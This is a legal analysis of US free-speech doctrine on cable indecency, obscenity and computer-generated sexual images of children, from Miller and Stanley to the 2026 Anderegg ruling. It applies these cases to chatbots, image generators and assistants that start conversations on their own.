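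In *Home Box Office, Inc. v. Wilkinson* (1982), Jenkins wrote that the state could punish obscenity on cable as it did elsewhere, but that nudity alone is not obscene. Utah said that it was protecting children, yet the statute did not mention them and applied equally to homes without children. Jenkins advised parents who disliked *The Dukes of Hazzard* to turn it off. The 2010 edition of the Utah Code still included the section, titled *Distribution of pornographic material through cable television prohibited*.

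Later that year Jenkins heard a challenge to an ordinance in Roy, a small Utah city. Under the ordinance, a cable company could lose its franchise for showing a film the city considered indecent, and the company had once shut down its movie channels out of fear. The city argued that so many residents had cable that it had become as pervasive as radio. In *Community Television of Utah, Inc. v. Roy City* (1982), Jenkins replied that by this reasoning a best-selling book would lose protection as its sales grew. He compared cable with broadcasting on nine points and gave most weight to viewers' choices. Cable customers sign a contract, select channels, receive previews and can cancel their service, whereas broadcast audiences have no subscription to cancel.

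Miami adopted its own ordinance in January 1983. The city manager could bring a complaint, preside over the hearing, decide the case, and then suspend a cable company's licence for up to nine days or end it. Ruben Cruz, a subscriber, sued, and HBO joined him. The Eleventh Circuit's *Cruz v. Ferre* (1985) held that cable does not "intrude" into the home, because customers choose to subscribe and decide each month whether to continue. Parents could check programme guides that flagged nudity and violence, and could get a free "lockbox" to block chosen channels. Even if *Pacifica* had applied, the judges would have struck down the ordinance because it covered every hour of the day. They also found that giving the city manager all those roles violated due process.

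Utah tried again in April 1983, this time passing the Cable Television Programming Decency Act over the governor's veto. The Act replaced criminal penalties with civil fines of up to $1,000 for a first offence and $10,000 for a second. It defined indecency partly by "the time, place, manner and context" of a programme. The attorney general promised not to enforce it between midnight and 7 a.m., but his successor could have dropped that promise, and local officials could enforce the Act at any hour.

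In *Community Television v. Wilkinson* (1985), Judge Aldon Anderson of the same Utah court struck down the Act as overbroad and vague. He called cable an invited guest and noted that in *Pacifica* the station's only penalty was a note in its file. Utah also argued that the state had to step in because some parents would fail to supervise their children. Anderson answered that parents have a right to show their children material that the state dislikes, and the Act could remove that material from cable for those parents too.

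*Red Lion* had left open whether economic scarcity could justify regulation. An advocacy group, Morality in Media, argued that cable was economically scarce because most towns had a single cable company. Anderson was not sure that it was, but he held that it would make no difference. Cable channels do not interfere with one another and companies can add more as demand grows, so the government does not need to allocate them.

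In *Jones v. Wilkinson* (1986), the Tenth Circuit affirmed Anderson's decision. The Supreme Court affirmed in 1987 without an opinion, according to the Motion Picture Association's brief in the telephone case, *Sable Comm v. FCC* (1989). That settled Utah's case without committing the justices to his reasoning.

### The judge who thought cable was like radio

Judge Bobby Baldock of the Tenth Circuit voted against Utah's law but thought that *Pacifica* should cover cable. He reasoned that families watched cable and broadcast programmes on the same set in the same room, and that about 40 percent of households with a television subscribed to cable by then. Viewers flipping through channels landed in the middle of films and missed the warnings. The state said that fewer than one percent of subscribers had bought lockboxes, a figure the trial judge had not accepted as evidence. Baldock thought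 few people used them because they were complicated.

Baldock also disputed the idea that subscribers consent to whatever appears on cable. Unlike someone who buys a particular novel, they pay for a wide range of programmes without knowing what most of them will be. He thought Utah could move indecent programmes to late hours, but its Act banned them completely and did not clearly define what it banned.

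### *Denver Area*, provision by provision

A 1984 federal law made cable companies set aside some channels for outsiders and barred the companies from editing what appeared there. Businesses rented the leased channels, and residents, schools and local governments used the public access channels. In 1992 Congress let the companies refuse "patently offensive" sexual programmes on both kinds. Programmers and viewers sued, and the Supreme Court justices wrote six opinions, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Cable operators cannot be forced to block indecent programming* (1996).

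| Provision | What it did | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 10(a), leased channels | Let the cable company refuse indecent programmes | Upheld, 7 to 2 | Companies regained a choice they had held before 1984, and the government did not order them to refuse anything |
| Section 10(b), leased channels | Made companies that carried such programmes put them on one channel and block it until a subscriber asked in writing | Struck down, 6 to 3 | It burdened adults too much when milder tools existed |
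| Section 10(c), public access channels | Let the cable company refuse indecent programmes | Struck down, 5 to 4 | Companies had never controlled these channels, and local bodies already supervised them |

The ruling on section 10(b) is the most useful one for judging AI laws, because the government itself imposed that restriction. In *Denver Area Ed. Telecommunications Consortium, Inc. v. FCC* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court stressed practical obstacles. Cable companies had up to 30 days to act on a request to unblock programming, so subscribers had to plan well ahead, and they could not ask for just one or two programmes. Some would also worry that the list of people who had asked might leak. A state law requiring adults to apply in writing before a chatbot would discuss sex would face all of these objections.

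The Court was less clear about the status of cable itself than the lower courts had been. Justice Breyer, writing for four justices, one short of a majority, declined to choose between the analogies to broadcasting, newspapers and telephones while the technology was changing so fast. He also said, in a view close to Baldock's, that cable was at least as accessible to children as broadcasting and had a similarly pervasive presence. A year later, in *Reno v. ACLU*, the Court refused to treat the internet like broadcasting, and in *United States v. Playboy* (2000) it applied strict scrutiny to a federal restriction on cable's sex channels.

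### Chatbots, image generators and assistants that speak first

Scarcity gives a state almost no basis for regulating chatbots, because one chatbot's answers do not interfere with another's and the government does not have to ration the right to run one. A state could argue that only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models, but that is economic scarcity. Anderson rejected that argument for an industry that usually had one supplier per town, and the Supreme Court rejected it for newspapers in 1974. Users can also put the same question to several chatbots. Even if a court accepted the argument, *Red Lion* would help a state that wanted to require models to present opposing views more than one that wanted to forbid an output.

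The argument that a medium intrudes on its audience is weakest for image generators. The user has to describe a picture, which is a more deliberate act than dialling a recorded message, and gets roughly what they described. If the software adds nudity that nobody requested, a state could probably forbid that without denying it to adults who want it.

Users also have to seek out a chatbot, but Baldock's point about consent is stronger here than it was for cable. A program guide can't list what a model has not yet written, and a long role-play can turn sexual when the user only wanted an adventure story. The closest precedent against this objection is *Sable*, where callers also had not heard the messages they paid for. Requiring the provider to ask before a conversation turns sexual would address the surprise without restricting adults' access.

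An assistant that starts conversations by itself comes much closer to Carlin's broadcast. A smart speaker might, for example, tell a dirty joke at dinner without warning, with a five-year-old listening. Under the theories in the previous section, the listener's right is also weak here because no one sought the speech.

Still, the family chose the device and can silence it, whereas the radio listener of 1973 could not make the station stop sending. The Court's rulings on mail are therefore a better guide than *Pacifica*. In *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* (1983), it protected unsolicited advertisements for contraceptives because it considered throwing them away an acceptable burden. In 1970 it had upheld a law that let a household order a sender of erotic advertising to stop. A state could therefore require an assistant to have an off switch for unprompted messages, and perhaps require it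 to leave sexual ones off until an adult turns them on. The state would have no similar ground for restricting the assistant's replies to questions.

The strongest argument for weaker protection is that children can reach chatbots easily. When the Eleventh Circuit declined in *Cruz* to extend broadcasting's weaker protection to cable, it relied on the monthly bill, the programme guide and the parent's control of the subscription. A free chatbot may have no bill, it has no guide, and a teenager can open an account on a phone without telling anyone. With a voice mode, even a child who cannot read can use it. Powell's compromise of keeping indecent material to the late evening does not work either, since people use chatbots individually and at any time. A judge could therefore accept the reasoning in *Cruz* and still give chatbots weaker protection.

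The best argument against treating a chatbot like radio is that a radio station sends one signal to everybody. In 1973 the station could not play Carlin to the father and something else to the son, so protecting the child meant keeping the programme from adults at that hour too. A chatbot provider can give two people different answers, and it can offer parents controls that work like a lockbox. Baldock's figures suggest that it is uncertain how many parents will use them, but that is a reason to require better controls or age checks. Since *Paxton*, a state can require age checks for sexual material that is obscene for minors without having to show that a chatbot resembles a radio.

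States will still want to cite *Pacifica*, because it covers speech that *Paxton* does not. Swearing, crude jokes and declarations of love are not obscene even for children. To keep them from teenagers, a state has to satisfy strict scrutiny or convince a court that the medium deserves less protection. The argument for less protection is somewhat better for an open-weight model on a family computer, where no provider can tell the child from the parent. But a parent who owns the computer has about as much control as a cable subscriber with a lockbox.

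## Obscenity law and the move to home video

Courts struck down most bans on indecent speech over the telephone and cable because adults have a right to hear and see such speech. Adults have no such right to buy obscenity, and government may ban its sale in any medium. The obscenity ban is the one broad ban on adult sexual material that American courts have left standing, and it applies to the output of generative models. Prosecutors now seldom use it, partly because of the videocassette.

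### From *Roth* to *Miller*

In *Roth v. United States* (1957) the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who had mailed obscene circulars and an obscene book. Five justices held that the First Amendment does not protect obscenity, because it is "utterly without redeeming social importance". They told juries to consider the work as a whole and its effect on the average person.

For the next 16 years, no majority of the Court could agree on a fuller definition. In 1966 three justices said that a prosecutor had to prove a book was "utterly without redeeming social value", which in practice meant proving a negative. The Court then began reversing convictions without explanation whenever five justices, each applying their own test, thought the material was protected. It decided 31 cases this way.

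Marvin Miller gave the justices a chance to start again. He had mailed five unrequested brochures for illustrated sex books to a restaurant in Newport Beach, California, where the manager opened the envelope with his mother. By five votes to four, the U.S. Supreme Court, in *Miller v. California* (1973), adopted a new definition and sent his case back to the state courts. A jury must find all three of these things before it can call a work obscene:

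| Part of the test | What the jury must find | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prurient interest | The average person, applying community standards, would find that the work as a whole appeals to a shameful or morbid interest in sex | A film made up of sex scenes may qualify; a two-hour drama with one such scene probably would not |
| Patent offensiveness | The work shows or describes, in a patently offensive way, sexual conduct that the law specifically names | A close-up film of intercourse may qualify; a nude portrait would not |
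| No serious value | The work as a whole lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value | A medical textbook has serious value, however graphic its pictures |

Chief Justice Burger thought it unrealistic to make Maine or Mississippi accept what Las Vegas tolerates, so jurors may apply local standards to the first two parts of the test. Justice Brennan, who had written *Roth*, dissented. He had concluded that no definition could separate obscenity from protected speech clearly enough to justify keeping obscene material from willing adults.

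The Court soon limited local juries' power to find works obscene. In 1974 it overturned a Georgia theatre manager's conviction for showing *Carnal Knowledge*, a Hollywood film with some nudity and no explicit sex. In 1987 it held that jurors must ask whether a reasonable person would find serious value in a work, so a work does not lose protection just because people in a particular town see none.

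### A right to own, but not to buy

In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed Robert Stanley's conviction for possessing obscene films at home, even though it assumed the films were obscene. Police had found them in a desk drawer while searching his house for evidence of illegal bookmaking. Justice Marshall wrote that the government has "no business" telling people what to read or watch alone at home. Georgia argued that obscene films might lead to sexual violence. Marshall found little evidence for this, and added that a state could no more ban possession of the films on that ground than it could ban chemistry books because some readers might make their own liquor.

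Dealers and travellers then argued that a right to own obscene films must include a right to obtain them. The Court rejected every version of this argument:

- Norman Reidel sold a one-dollar booklet on imported pornography by mail to buyers who said they were over 21. The U.S. Supreme Court, in *United States v. Reidel* (1971), held that Stanley's right to read such a booklet gave Reidel no right to sell it.
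- A traveller named Paladini flew into Los Angeles from Mexico with films and photographs. The government accepted that they were for his own use, but the U.S. Supreme Court, in *United States v. 12 200-ft. Reels of Film* (1973), let customs officers seize material of this kind if it was obscene.
- George Orito carried 83 reels by airline from San Francisco to Milwaukee. The U.S. Supreme Court, in *United States v. Orito* (1973), held that the privacy of the home does not follow a film onto a plane, whatever the owner plans to do with it.
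- Two Atlanta cinemas had plain fronts and a sign turning away anyone under 21. In *Paris Adult Theatre I v. Slaton* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a willing adult audience did not protect the owners, and that Georgia did not need scientific proof that the films did harm.

These rulings left people free to watch an obscene film at home but gave nobody the right to supply it. In a 1971 U.S. Supreme Court customs case, Justice Black complained in dissent that *Stanley* might end up protecting only a man who wrote, printed and read his salacious books in his own home.

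### What the videocassette changed

In the Atlanta case the Court relied heavily on the public setting. It spoke of the quality of life in a community and the tone of commerce in city centres, and both arguments assume a cinema on a street. Around one American household in a hundred had a video recorder in 1980, and about two in three did by 1990. Eric Schlosser reported in *U.S. News & World Report* in 1997 that rentals of hard-core tapes had risen from 75 million in 1985 to 490 million in 1992. The customer now rented a tape from a neighbourhood shop and watched it at home, where *Stanley* protected him. The shop had no more protection than the Atlanta cinemas, but it drew less attention, and its customers were the people from whom a court would pick a jury. (Britain met the same technology with a law of 1984 that required an official certificate for most videos.)

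Federal prosecutors were already bringing few cases. The Attorney General's Commission on Pornography counted 100 people indicted under the federal obscenity laws between January 1978 and February 1986, about 12 a year nationwide, and 71 convicted. It urged much stricter enforcement, and in 1987 the Justice Department set up a special obscenity unit. One of the unit's methods was to charge a mail-order company in several conservative districts at once, so that the cost of defending itself everywhere might put it out of business. In 1992 the Tenth Circuit allowed the owner of the Adam & Eve catalogue to challenge such a prosecution, because the First Amendment does not let officials use obscenity charges to suppress lawful material.

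Local standards did not always help the prosecution. In 1990 a Cincinnati jury acquitted a museum and its director over an exhibition that included sexually explicit photographs by Robert Mapplethorpe. In Utah County, one of the most conservative places in the country, prosecutors charged Larry Peterman for renting adult tapes from his video shop. His lawyer gathered evidence that residents were buying a lot of similar material through satellite and cable, and that a hotel near the courthouse offered it to guests. *The New York Times* reported in October 2000 that the jury had acquitted him. Private viewing had made it hard for a prosecutor to claim that the community rejected such material.

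The Justice Department tried again with a task force in 2005. It won some cases. A Los Angeles jury convicted Ira Isaacs in 2012, after two mistrials, for selling films of bestiality and excrement. But a judge in Washington threw out the charges against the producer John Stagliano in 2010 for lack of evidence, and the department closed the task force in 2011. The law professors Volokh and Bambauer said in a podcast recorded before the *Paxton* decision that obscenity prosecutions are very rare unless the case has some special feature, such as fictional child abuse. In a 1999 Nebraska case, a court found a cable-access scene of a masturbating clown in space obscene, but Bambauer said viewers today would find it mild.

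The law could deter sellers even though prosecutions were few. A shop owner who read about Peterman's trial could see that he might spend years winning an acquittal and lose his business anyway. An AI company may likewise conclude that a single indictment could do it serious harm even if it won. Still, the market for explicit video grew enormously while the ban remained law, so a legislature that copies *Miller* into an AI statute should not expect the wording alone to reduce the supply of explicit material.

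### Two attempts to go further

Some legislators tried to restrict material that *Miller* does not reach. In 1984 Indianapolis adopted an ordinance based on the work of Catharine MacKinnon and Andrea Dworkin, feminist writers who saw pornography as a form of sex discrimination. The ordinance defined pornography as the graphic, sexually explicit subordination of women, in pictures or words, that also included at least one of several listed elements, such as women shown enjoying rape or humiliation. Women could complain to a city office, which could order sellers to stop.

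The Seventh Circuit struck down Indianapolis's anti-pornography ordinance in *American Booksellers Association v. Hudnut* (1985). The ordinance did not require the city to show that a work appealed to prurient interest or was offensive, and it made no exception for literary value. Judge Easterbrook noted that a very explicit work could be lawful if it showed women as equals, while a much milder one could be unlawful if it showed them as submissive, so the city was discriminating by viewpoint. He accepted the city's premise that such images help to keep women subordinate, but he thought this showed the power of the speech and did not justify banning it. The Supreme Court affirmed without an opinion in 1986. A law forbidding image generators to produce sexual pictures that "demean women" would fail for the same reason, however good the evidence of harm.

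A 1989 Missouri law restricted videos for violence rather than sex. It barred shops from renting or selling certain violent videos to anyone under 17 and required them to keep the tapes in a separate area. The law adapted the obscenity test to cover videos that appealed to a morbid interest in violence, were patently offensive, and had no serious value for young people. In *Video Software Dealers Association v. Webster* (1992), the Eighth Circuit held that violence without sex is not obscene, applied strict scrutiny, and struck down the law. Missouri said it was aiming at "slasher" films, but the statute contained neither that limit nor a definition of violence. It also punished dealers who did not know what a tape contained. The Supreme Court struck down California's law on violent video games in 2011.

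### Applying *Miller* to a model

A jury in an obscenity case has to consider the work as a whole, but it is often unclear where a work in a chat begins and ends. Suppose a user and a chatbot write a detective story over 300 messages, and message 212 is an explicit sex scene. A jury might call that message obscene on its own, but would be less likely to if it judged the whole story. The story is the better choice, since the message makes little sense without it and *Roth* was meant to stop prosecutors from picking out passages. But a session can also contain a tax question, a recipe and then pornography, and the unrelated messages should not protect the pornography. The justices said in *Miller* that a quotation from Voltaire on the flyleaf cannot save an obscene book. The sensible unit is the continuous piece the user was asking for, whether that took one message or hundreds. A provider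 could not defend an obscene piece by pointing to the good poetry its model writes for others, just as a bookshop cannot defend an obscene book by pointing to the other books it sells.

A generated picture will usually stand alone. Justice Marshall objected in 1971 to judging photographs apart from the book they were meant to illustrate, and an artist drafting panels for a graphic novel could make the same objection. But if she posts a single panel online, a court would probably judge that panel by itself.

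The question of which community's standards apply is more difficult for providers. Federal prosecutors can generally bring an obscenity case either where the material was sent or where it was received. Robert and Carleen Thomas ran a members-only computer bulletin board from Milpitas, California, and in 1994 a jury in Memphis convicted them over images that a postal inspector had downloaded there. The Sixth Circuit upheld the convictions in 1996, noting that the couple knew where their members lived and could have refused those in places with strict standards. A chatbot company that has its customers' billing addresses is in a similar position. The Ninth Circuit held in 2009 that juries should apply a national standard to obscene email, but other courts have not followed it, so a cautious provider has to consider the standards of the strictest communities where it has customers.

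Peterman's defence could also work for a provider, because its logs would show how many people in the county had asked for similar material. Using the logs would mean telling a court, at least in aggregate, what local users typed in private. Personalised output might also help the prosecution. Jurors normally consider the average person, but when a seller aims material at a group with unusual sexual tastes, the Court has let them consider its appeal to that group. Output written to one user's request might therefore be judged by its appeal to that user.

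Text alone can be obscene. The *Miller* test covers work that "depicts or describes" sexual conduct, and the same day the Court announced it, the justices held in *Kaplan v. California* that a novel without pictures could be obscene. Convictions for text have been scarce since then, and the recent ones mostly involve sexual material about children. In 2022, for example, the Fifth Circuit upheld convictions of Thomas Arthur, who ran a website of written stories about child sexual abuse. A chatbot that writes explicit scenes between adults carries some legal risk, but little in the last few decades suggests that prosecutors would target it first.

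Under *Smith v. California*, the bookseller case, a prosecutor would also have to prove that the provider knew what the material contained. That requirement helps a provider whose filters missed something, but it helps much less if the provider advertised an uncensored mode or delivered pictures that its own software had flagged.

The hardest case is a person who uses an image model on a home computer to make an obscene picture of imaginary adults and shows it to nobody. Justice Black's example of a man with a printing press in his basement was a joke in 1971, but a graphics card now makes this kind of private production practical. *Stanley* protects keeping the picture. It is unclear whether it also protects making one, because the Georgia statute punished manufacture only when the maker meant to sell, expose or circulate the result, and Stanley himself had manufactured nothing. Justice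 Harlan thought in 1971 that *Stanley* protected the "memorabilia of a man's thoughts and dreams", a phrase that fits a picture made from one's own prompt better than a bought film.

There are two arguments on the other side. In Paladini's case the Court worried that modern technology could copy a single private film cheaply and spread it widely, which is a stronger worry for a digital file. The Court also warned against extending *Stanley* by small, reasonable-looking steps. But making a picture for oneself is hard to separate from possessing it, because the file is on the owner's disk as soon as the software finishes. If the state could punish the making, the right to possess would be worth very little to people who make their own pictures. In August 2026 the Seventh Circuit rejected a charge of possessing obscene generated images at home, but a production charge remained, according to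 LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026).

A user of a hosted model has a weaker claim than someone who runs a model at home, even if both get the same picture from the same prompt. Only the home user can say that the picture never left the house. The provider of a hosted model makes the picture on its own machines and sends it across state lines, much as Reidel used the post. Federal law forbids using an "interactive computer service" to carry obscene matter, or knowingly receiving it that way.

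## Computer-made sexual images of children

*Stanley* lets a person keep an obscene film at home, but it does not cover sexual photographs of children. The Supreme Court treats child sexual abuse material (CSAM) as its own category of unprotected speech, because making such a picture harms the child in it. That reason does not apply when the child is imaginary. Congress has tried twice to ban virtual CSAM, meaning sexual images of children made without a real child. The Court struck down the main part of the first ban in 2002. In August 2026 a federal appeals court refused to let prosecutors use part of the second against a man accused of keeping AI-generated images at home.

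### Why the law bans pictures of real children

Paul Ferber, who owned a Manhattan bookshop, sold an undercover officer two sexual films of young boys. A jury acquitted him of promoting obscenity but convicted him under a New York law that did not require the films to be obscene. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982) the Supreme Court upheld that law without dissent. Justice White reasoned that the films were a permanent record of abuse, so their circulation hurt the child again, and that the money from selling them gave people a motive to produce more. He considered the *Miller* test for obscenity irrelevant because a film's artistic value makes no difference to the child. He added that a director who needed such a scene could cast an adult who looked younger.

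Clyde Osborne kept four sexually explicit photographs of an adolescent boy at his home in Ohio. He relied on *Stanley*, but in *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) the Court held, six to three, that a state may ban possession of CSAM even at home. It ordered a new trial, however, because the judge had not told the jury everything the state had to prove. The Court distinguished *Stanley* because Ohio wanted to protect children by shrinking the market, whereas Georgia had wanted to protect Stanley's mind from obscene films. It also noted that abusers show such pictures to other children to draw them into sex. The government later relied on this point to defend a ban on virtual images, since an abuser could use a picture of an imaginary child the same way.

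### The 1996 Act and the government's four arguments

The Child Pornography Prevention Act of 1996 extended the federal ban to any image that "appears to be" of a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct. A first offence was punishable by up to 15 years in prison. A trade association for the adult entertainment industry sued, and in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) six justices voted to strike down that provision.

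Justice Kennedy's majority opinion first noted that the Act did not use the *Miller* test, so one scene could make a serious work criminal. Kennedy mentioned *Romeo and Juliet*, whose heroine is 13, and the films *Traffic* and *American Beauty*. Since the Act reached well beyond obscenity, the government needed *Ferber* to justify it. But *Ferber* was about how a work was made, and Justice White's opinion in that case had treated young-looking adults as a lawful alternative. The government then offered four other reasons for the ban.

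The government argued that abusers could use virtual images to seduce children. Kennedy answered that they could also use cartoons, video games and candy. The state can punish an adult who gives a child unsuitable material, but it cannot ban that material for all adults just because a child might see it.

The government also said that virtual images whet the appetites of paedophiles and encourage them to act. Kennedy replied that a tendency to encourage crime is not enough to justify a ban on speech. He said the government had shown only a remote connection between the images and any abuse, and would need a "significantly stronger, more direct connection".

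The market argument was that people trade virtual and real images together, so the state has to suppress both to end the trade. Kennedy found this "somewhat implausible" because, if buyers could not tell the two apart, the virtual pictures would drive out the real ones. Few pornographers would risk prosecution for abusing children when they could sell a substitute.

Finally, the government said that experts might be unable to tell whether a picture showed a real child, which would let guilty people escape conviction. Kennedy answered that the state may not suppress lawful speech in order to suppress unlawful speech. The Act let some defendants avoid conviction by proving that they had used only adults, but he saw serious difficulties in making a speaker prove that his speech is lawful. For example, someone who merely owns a picture may not know how it was made.

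The justices disagreed most about the difficulty of proving that an image shows a real child. Justice O'Connor, joined by Chief Justice Rehnquist and Justice Scalia, would have upheld a ban on images that are virtually indistinguishable from real ones. Justice Thomas voted with the majority because the government had shown that defendants claimed their pictures were computer-made, but not that any had won with that claim. He thought a ban might be constitutional if technology made the laws against real CSAM unenforceable.

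### The PROTECT Act and *United States v. Williams*

Congress responded in 2003 with the PROTECT Act, which used three narrower methods.

The first was close to O'Connor's position. The Act covers computer images "indistinguishable" from those of a real minor, but a defendant can avoid conviction by proving that no real child was involved. Hall and Carpenter (2026), in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, filed for a convicted Arkansas man, quote the Senate report's explanation that the bill was "not designed to challenge" the 2002 decision. The report also said that wholly virtual images would remain prohibitively expensive for the foreseeable future, and that nearly all CSAM therefore still showed real children.

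Congress also used obscenity law. A new section forbids producing, distributing or possessing an obscene picture of a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct, including drawings, cartoons, paintings and sculptures. Under its express terms, the minor need not exist. A companion clause dropped most of the *Miller* test for certain graphic images, but a federal judge in Iowa held that clause unconstitutional in 2008, in the case of a man who collected Japanese comics. Under the part that requires obscenity, the Fourth Circuit upheld a conviction for cartoons in 2008, and the Eighth Circuit did so in 2025 in the Arkansas case.

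Hall and Carpenter argue that a rough cartoon cannot be obscene because no child was involved in making it, but obscenity law has never depended on harm to a participant. In *Kaplan*, the Court allowed a state to treat a novel without pictures as obscene.

The third method was to punish offers and requests. The Act made it a crime to promote or ask for material in a way that reflects the belief, or is meant to make someone else believe, that it shows a real child. Michael Williams falsely told an undercover agent in a chat room that he had sexual pictures of his small daughter, though agents did find other CSAM on his computer. In *United States v. Williams* (2008), the Court upheld this part of the Act by seven votes to two. Justice Scalia wrote that the First Amendment does not protect an offer to make an illegal deal, even if the promised goods do not exist, just as a dealer who sells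 baking soda as cocaine can be guilty of a drug offence.

A person who passes off a virtual image as a photograph of a real child therefore commits a crime even if the image itself is lawful, but truthfully describing the image as computer-made is a crime only if it is obscene. Justice Souter warned in dissent that prosecutors could charge people for the offer and so punish trade in pictures that the 2002 decision protected.

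### *United States v. Anderegg*

In October 2023 Meta reported that an Instagram user had sent what looked like AI-generated sexual images of children to a minor's account. Investigators traced the sender's account to Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin. The Independent reported that more than 13,000 AI-generated images were on his devices, and that prosecutors said many of them were child sexual abuse material. A federal grand jury charged him with producing obscene images of minors, distributing them, sending them to a child under 16, and possessing them.

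Anderegg asked the trial court to dismiss the charges, claiming a right under *Stanley* both to possess and to produce obscene material in his own home. Judge James Peterson agreed about possession and dismissed that charge, but he kept the other three, including production. The government appealed the dismissal, so the appeals court considered only the possession charge.

On August 25, 2026, the Seventh Circuit unanimously affirmed. The court first considered whether the case falls within *Stanley* (LAW.co reproduces the full opinion). The government argued that it did not, because the statute applies only when the image, or something used to make it, has crossed state lines. Judge Lee answered that such clauses give Congress authority over a crime but do not describe what is wrong with it. Stanley's own film reels had almost certainly crossed state lines too. The later cases that narrowed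 *Stanley* all concerned importing, transporting or distributing obscene material, and the government conceded at oral argument that its possession charge relied solely on what Anderegg kept at home.

The government also read *Stanley* as a case about pictures of adults, citing a sentence in *Williams* that mentions "obscene material involving adults". Lee replied that *Stanley* depended on where the films were, not on what they showed.

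The remaining question was whether virtual images are so similar to real CSAM that *Osborne* should apply. The government's most important concession was that the charged images depicted no actual child and could not be linked to one. It still tried to distinguish the 2002 decision because the 1996 Act had covered material that was not obscene, while the new section covers only obscenity. But its reasons for banning possession were the same four that Kennedy had already rejected.

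Kennedy had said that stronger evidence that such images encourage abuse might suffice, but Lee found that the government had merely repeated the arguments in its brief from the earlier case. The judges looked at some research themselves and found it inconclusive. A 2021 study by the U.S. Sentencing Commission, the federal agency that writes sentencing guidelines, found that 43.9 percent of people sentenced for possessing CSAM had also engaged in aggravating conduct, earlier or at the same time. The figure covers only people already caught with illegal images, so it cannot show that viewing them caused the other conduct. In 2012 the commission reported that most research did not find that viewing alone, without other risk factors, causes people to commit sex offences.

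The panel admitted "some misgivings" but said that only the Supreme Court could change the rule. The Supreme Court might not accept the panel's reliance on the 2002 decision, which considered whether the four reasons justified banning speech that the First Amendment protects. Anderegg's images, if a jury found them obscene, would have no protection outside his home. The justices could therefore leave the 2002 decision intact and hold that the privacy right in *Stanley* gives way when an obscene image shows a child, as it did in *Osborne* for a different reason.

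Lee also wrote a concurring opinion, joined by Judge Kolar, asking the Supreme Court for guidance if a suitable case arises. He noted that O'Connor and Thomas had predicted the present difficulty. He raised two points that the government had not argued. Offenders may disguise photographs of real abuse to look computer-made, and researchers have found hundreds of CSAM images in a major dataset used to train image generators. He suggested that the concerns in *Osborne* apply again if demand for virtual images creates demand for real ones to train on. The record was too thin for the judges to decide either point.

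Several commentators want the Court to take up the issue. Lyons (2026) argues in *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography* that the 2002 justices could not have imagined such images at this scale and that their reasons at least need reconsidering. Calvert (2026) thinks the ruling shows that the Court has to clarify the law, in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*. In *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally Protected*, the child-protection group PACT urges the Court to revisit what it calls "dial-up-era jurisprudence."

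No rehearing request or Supreme Court filing in *Anderegg* was publicly known as of early December 2026. The government's ordinary 90-day period to ask the Supreme Court for review ended on November 23, but a justice can add up to 60 days, and a timely rehearing request would restart the 90-day period.

The ruling binds federal courts in Wisconsin, Illinois and Indiana. State courts must follow the Supreme Court's cases but not the Seventh Circuit's reading of them. That matters in Wisconsin. *Illinois man charged under Wisconsin AI child porn law* (Ramirez, 2026) describes a possession prosecution under a new state law on virtual images, in which the defence has already raised constitutional objections. State laws also differ. Oswalt (2025) notes that California's legislature described its 2024 law as aimed at obscene artificial images, and that Ohio, the state that won *Osborne*, had passed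 no similar law.

### Altered photographs of real children

Judges use the term "morphed images" for innocent photographs of real children that someone has altered to show the children in sexual scenes. The 1996 Act banned them in a separate provision, which nobody challenged in *Free Speech Coalition*. Kennedy wrote that such pictures "implicate the interests of real children" and are closer to the images in *Ferber*, but he did not rule on them.

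A memo for the North Dakota Legislature says that courts have consistently read federal law to prohibit altered images of identifiable minors. That fairly describes the results in the federal appeals courts, but the judges disagree about the reason. The Second Circuit in 2011 and the Fifth in 2020 treated morphed images as CSAM, outside the First Amendment, because they damage a real child's reputation and emotional health. The Eighth Circuit in 2014 declined to put an image outside the First Amendment on that basis when the bodies in it belonged to adults, since no child had been sexually abused in making it. It applied strict scrutiny but upheld the conviction, finding that the government had a compelling interest in protecting the child and no less restrictive way to do so.

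The New Hampshire Supreme Court ruled the other way in 2008. A summer camp photographer had put the faces of girls from the camp on adult bodies. The court reversed his convictions for possession, reasoning that the pictures had not harmed the girls as long as he kept them to himself.

The Sixth Circuit allowed a much harsher result against Dean Boland, a defence lawyer who altered stock photographs of two girls solely as trial exhibits, to show juries that real and virtual images are hard to tell apart. The girls' families sued, and in 2012 the court upheld damages of $300,000. Unlike the defendant in the New Hampshire case, Boland had shown the images to other people, but under the decision a good motive offers little protection.

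The federal statute prohibits an AI-generated picture only if it shows an identifiable child, such as a recognisable classmate. Whether the child is identifiable can be hard to establish when the face only roughly resembles someone. Laws on fake nude pictures of adults are based on the same concern about injury to a real person.

The decisions leave different rules for different kinds of picture:

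| What the image shows | Keeping it at home | Distributing it |
|---|---|---|
| A real child in sexual conduct | Crime | Crime |
| An identifiable child in an altered photograph | Crime in the federal courts that have ruled; protected in the New Hampshire case | Crime |
| No real child, obscene | Protected in the Seventh Circuit | Crime |
| No real child, not obscene | Protected | Protected, unless someone offers it as showing a real child |

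### What the CyberTipline figures count

Most numbers about AI and CSAM come from the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs. American online companies must report apparent CSAM there when they learn of it, though they need not search for it. NCMEC counted about 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and about 67,000 in 2024. *The New York Times* article that Lee cited in his concurrence gave 485,000 for the first half of 2025. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that the total for 2025 was more than a million.

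These figures count reports, not images, offenders or children. One report can contain many files, and several reports can concern one person. According to the North Dakota memo, the category includes users who only tried to generate or possess virtual images as well as those who did.

Bloomberg reported that the great majority of the reports in the 2025 total came from Amazon, which had scanned data collected for training AI and found existing abuse material rather than pictures made by a model. The jump from 2024 to 2025 therefore mostly reflects one company's scanning, and a government lawyer who cited it as proof of a surge in virtual CSAM would be misusing it. The total gives more support to Lee's concern about what is in training data.

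### Do indistinguishable images change the answer?

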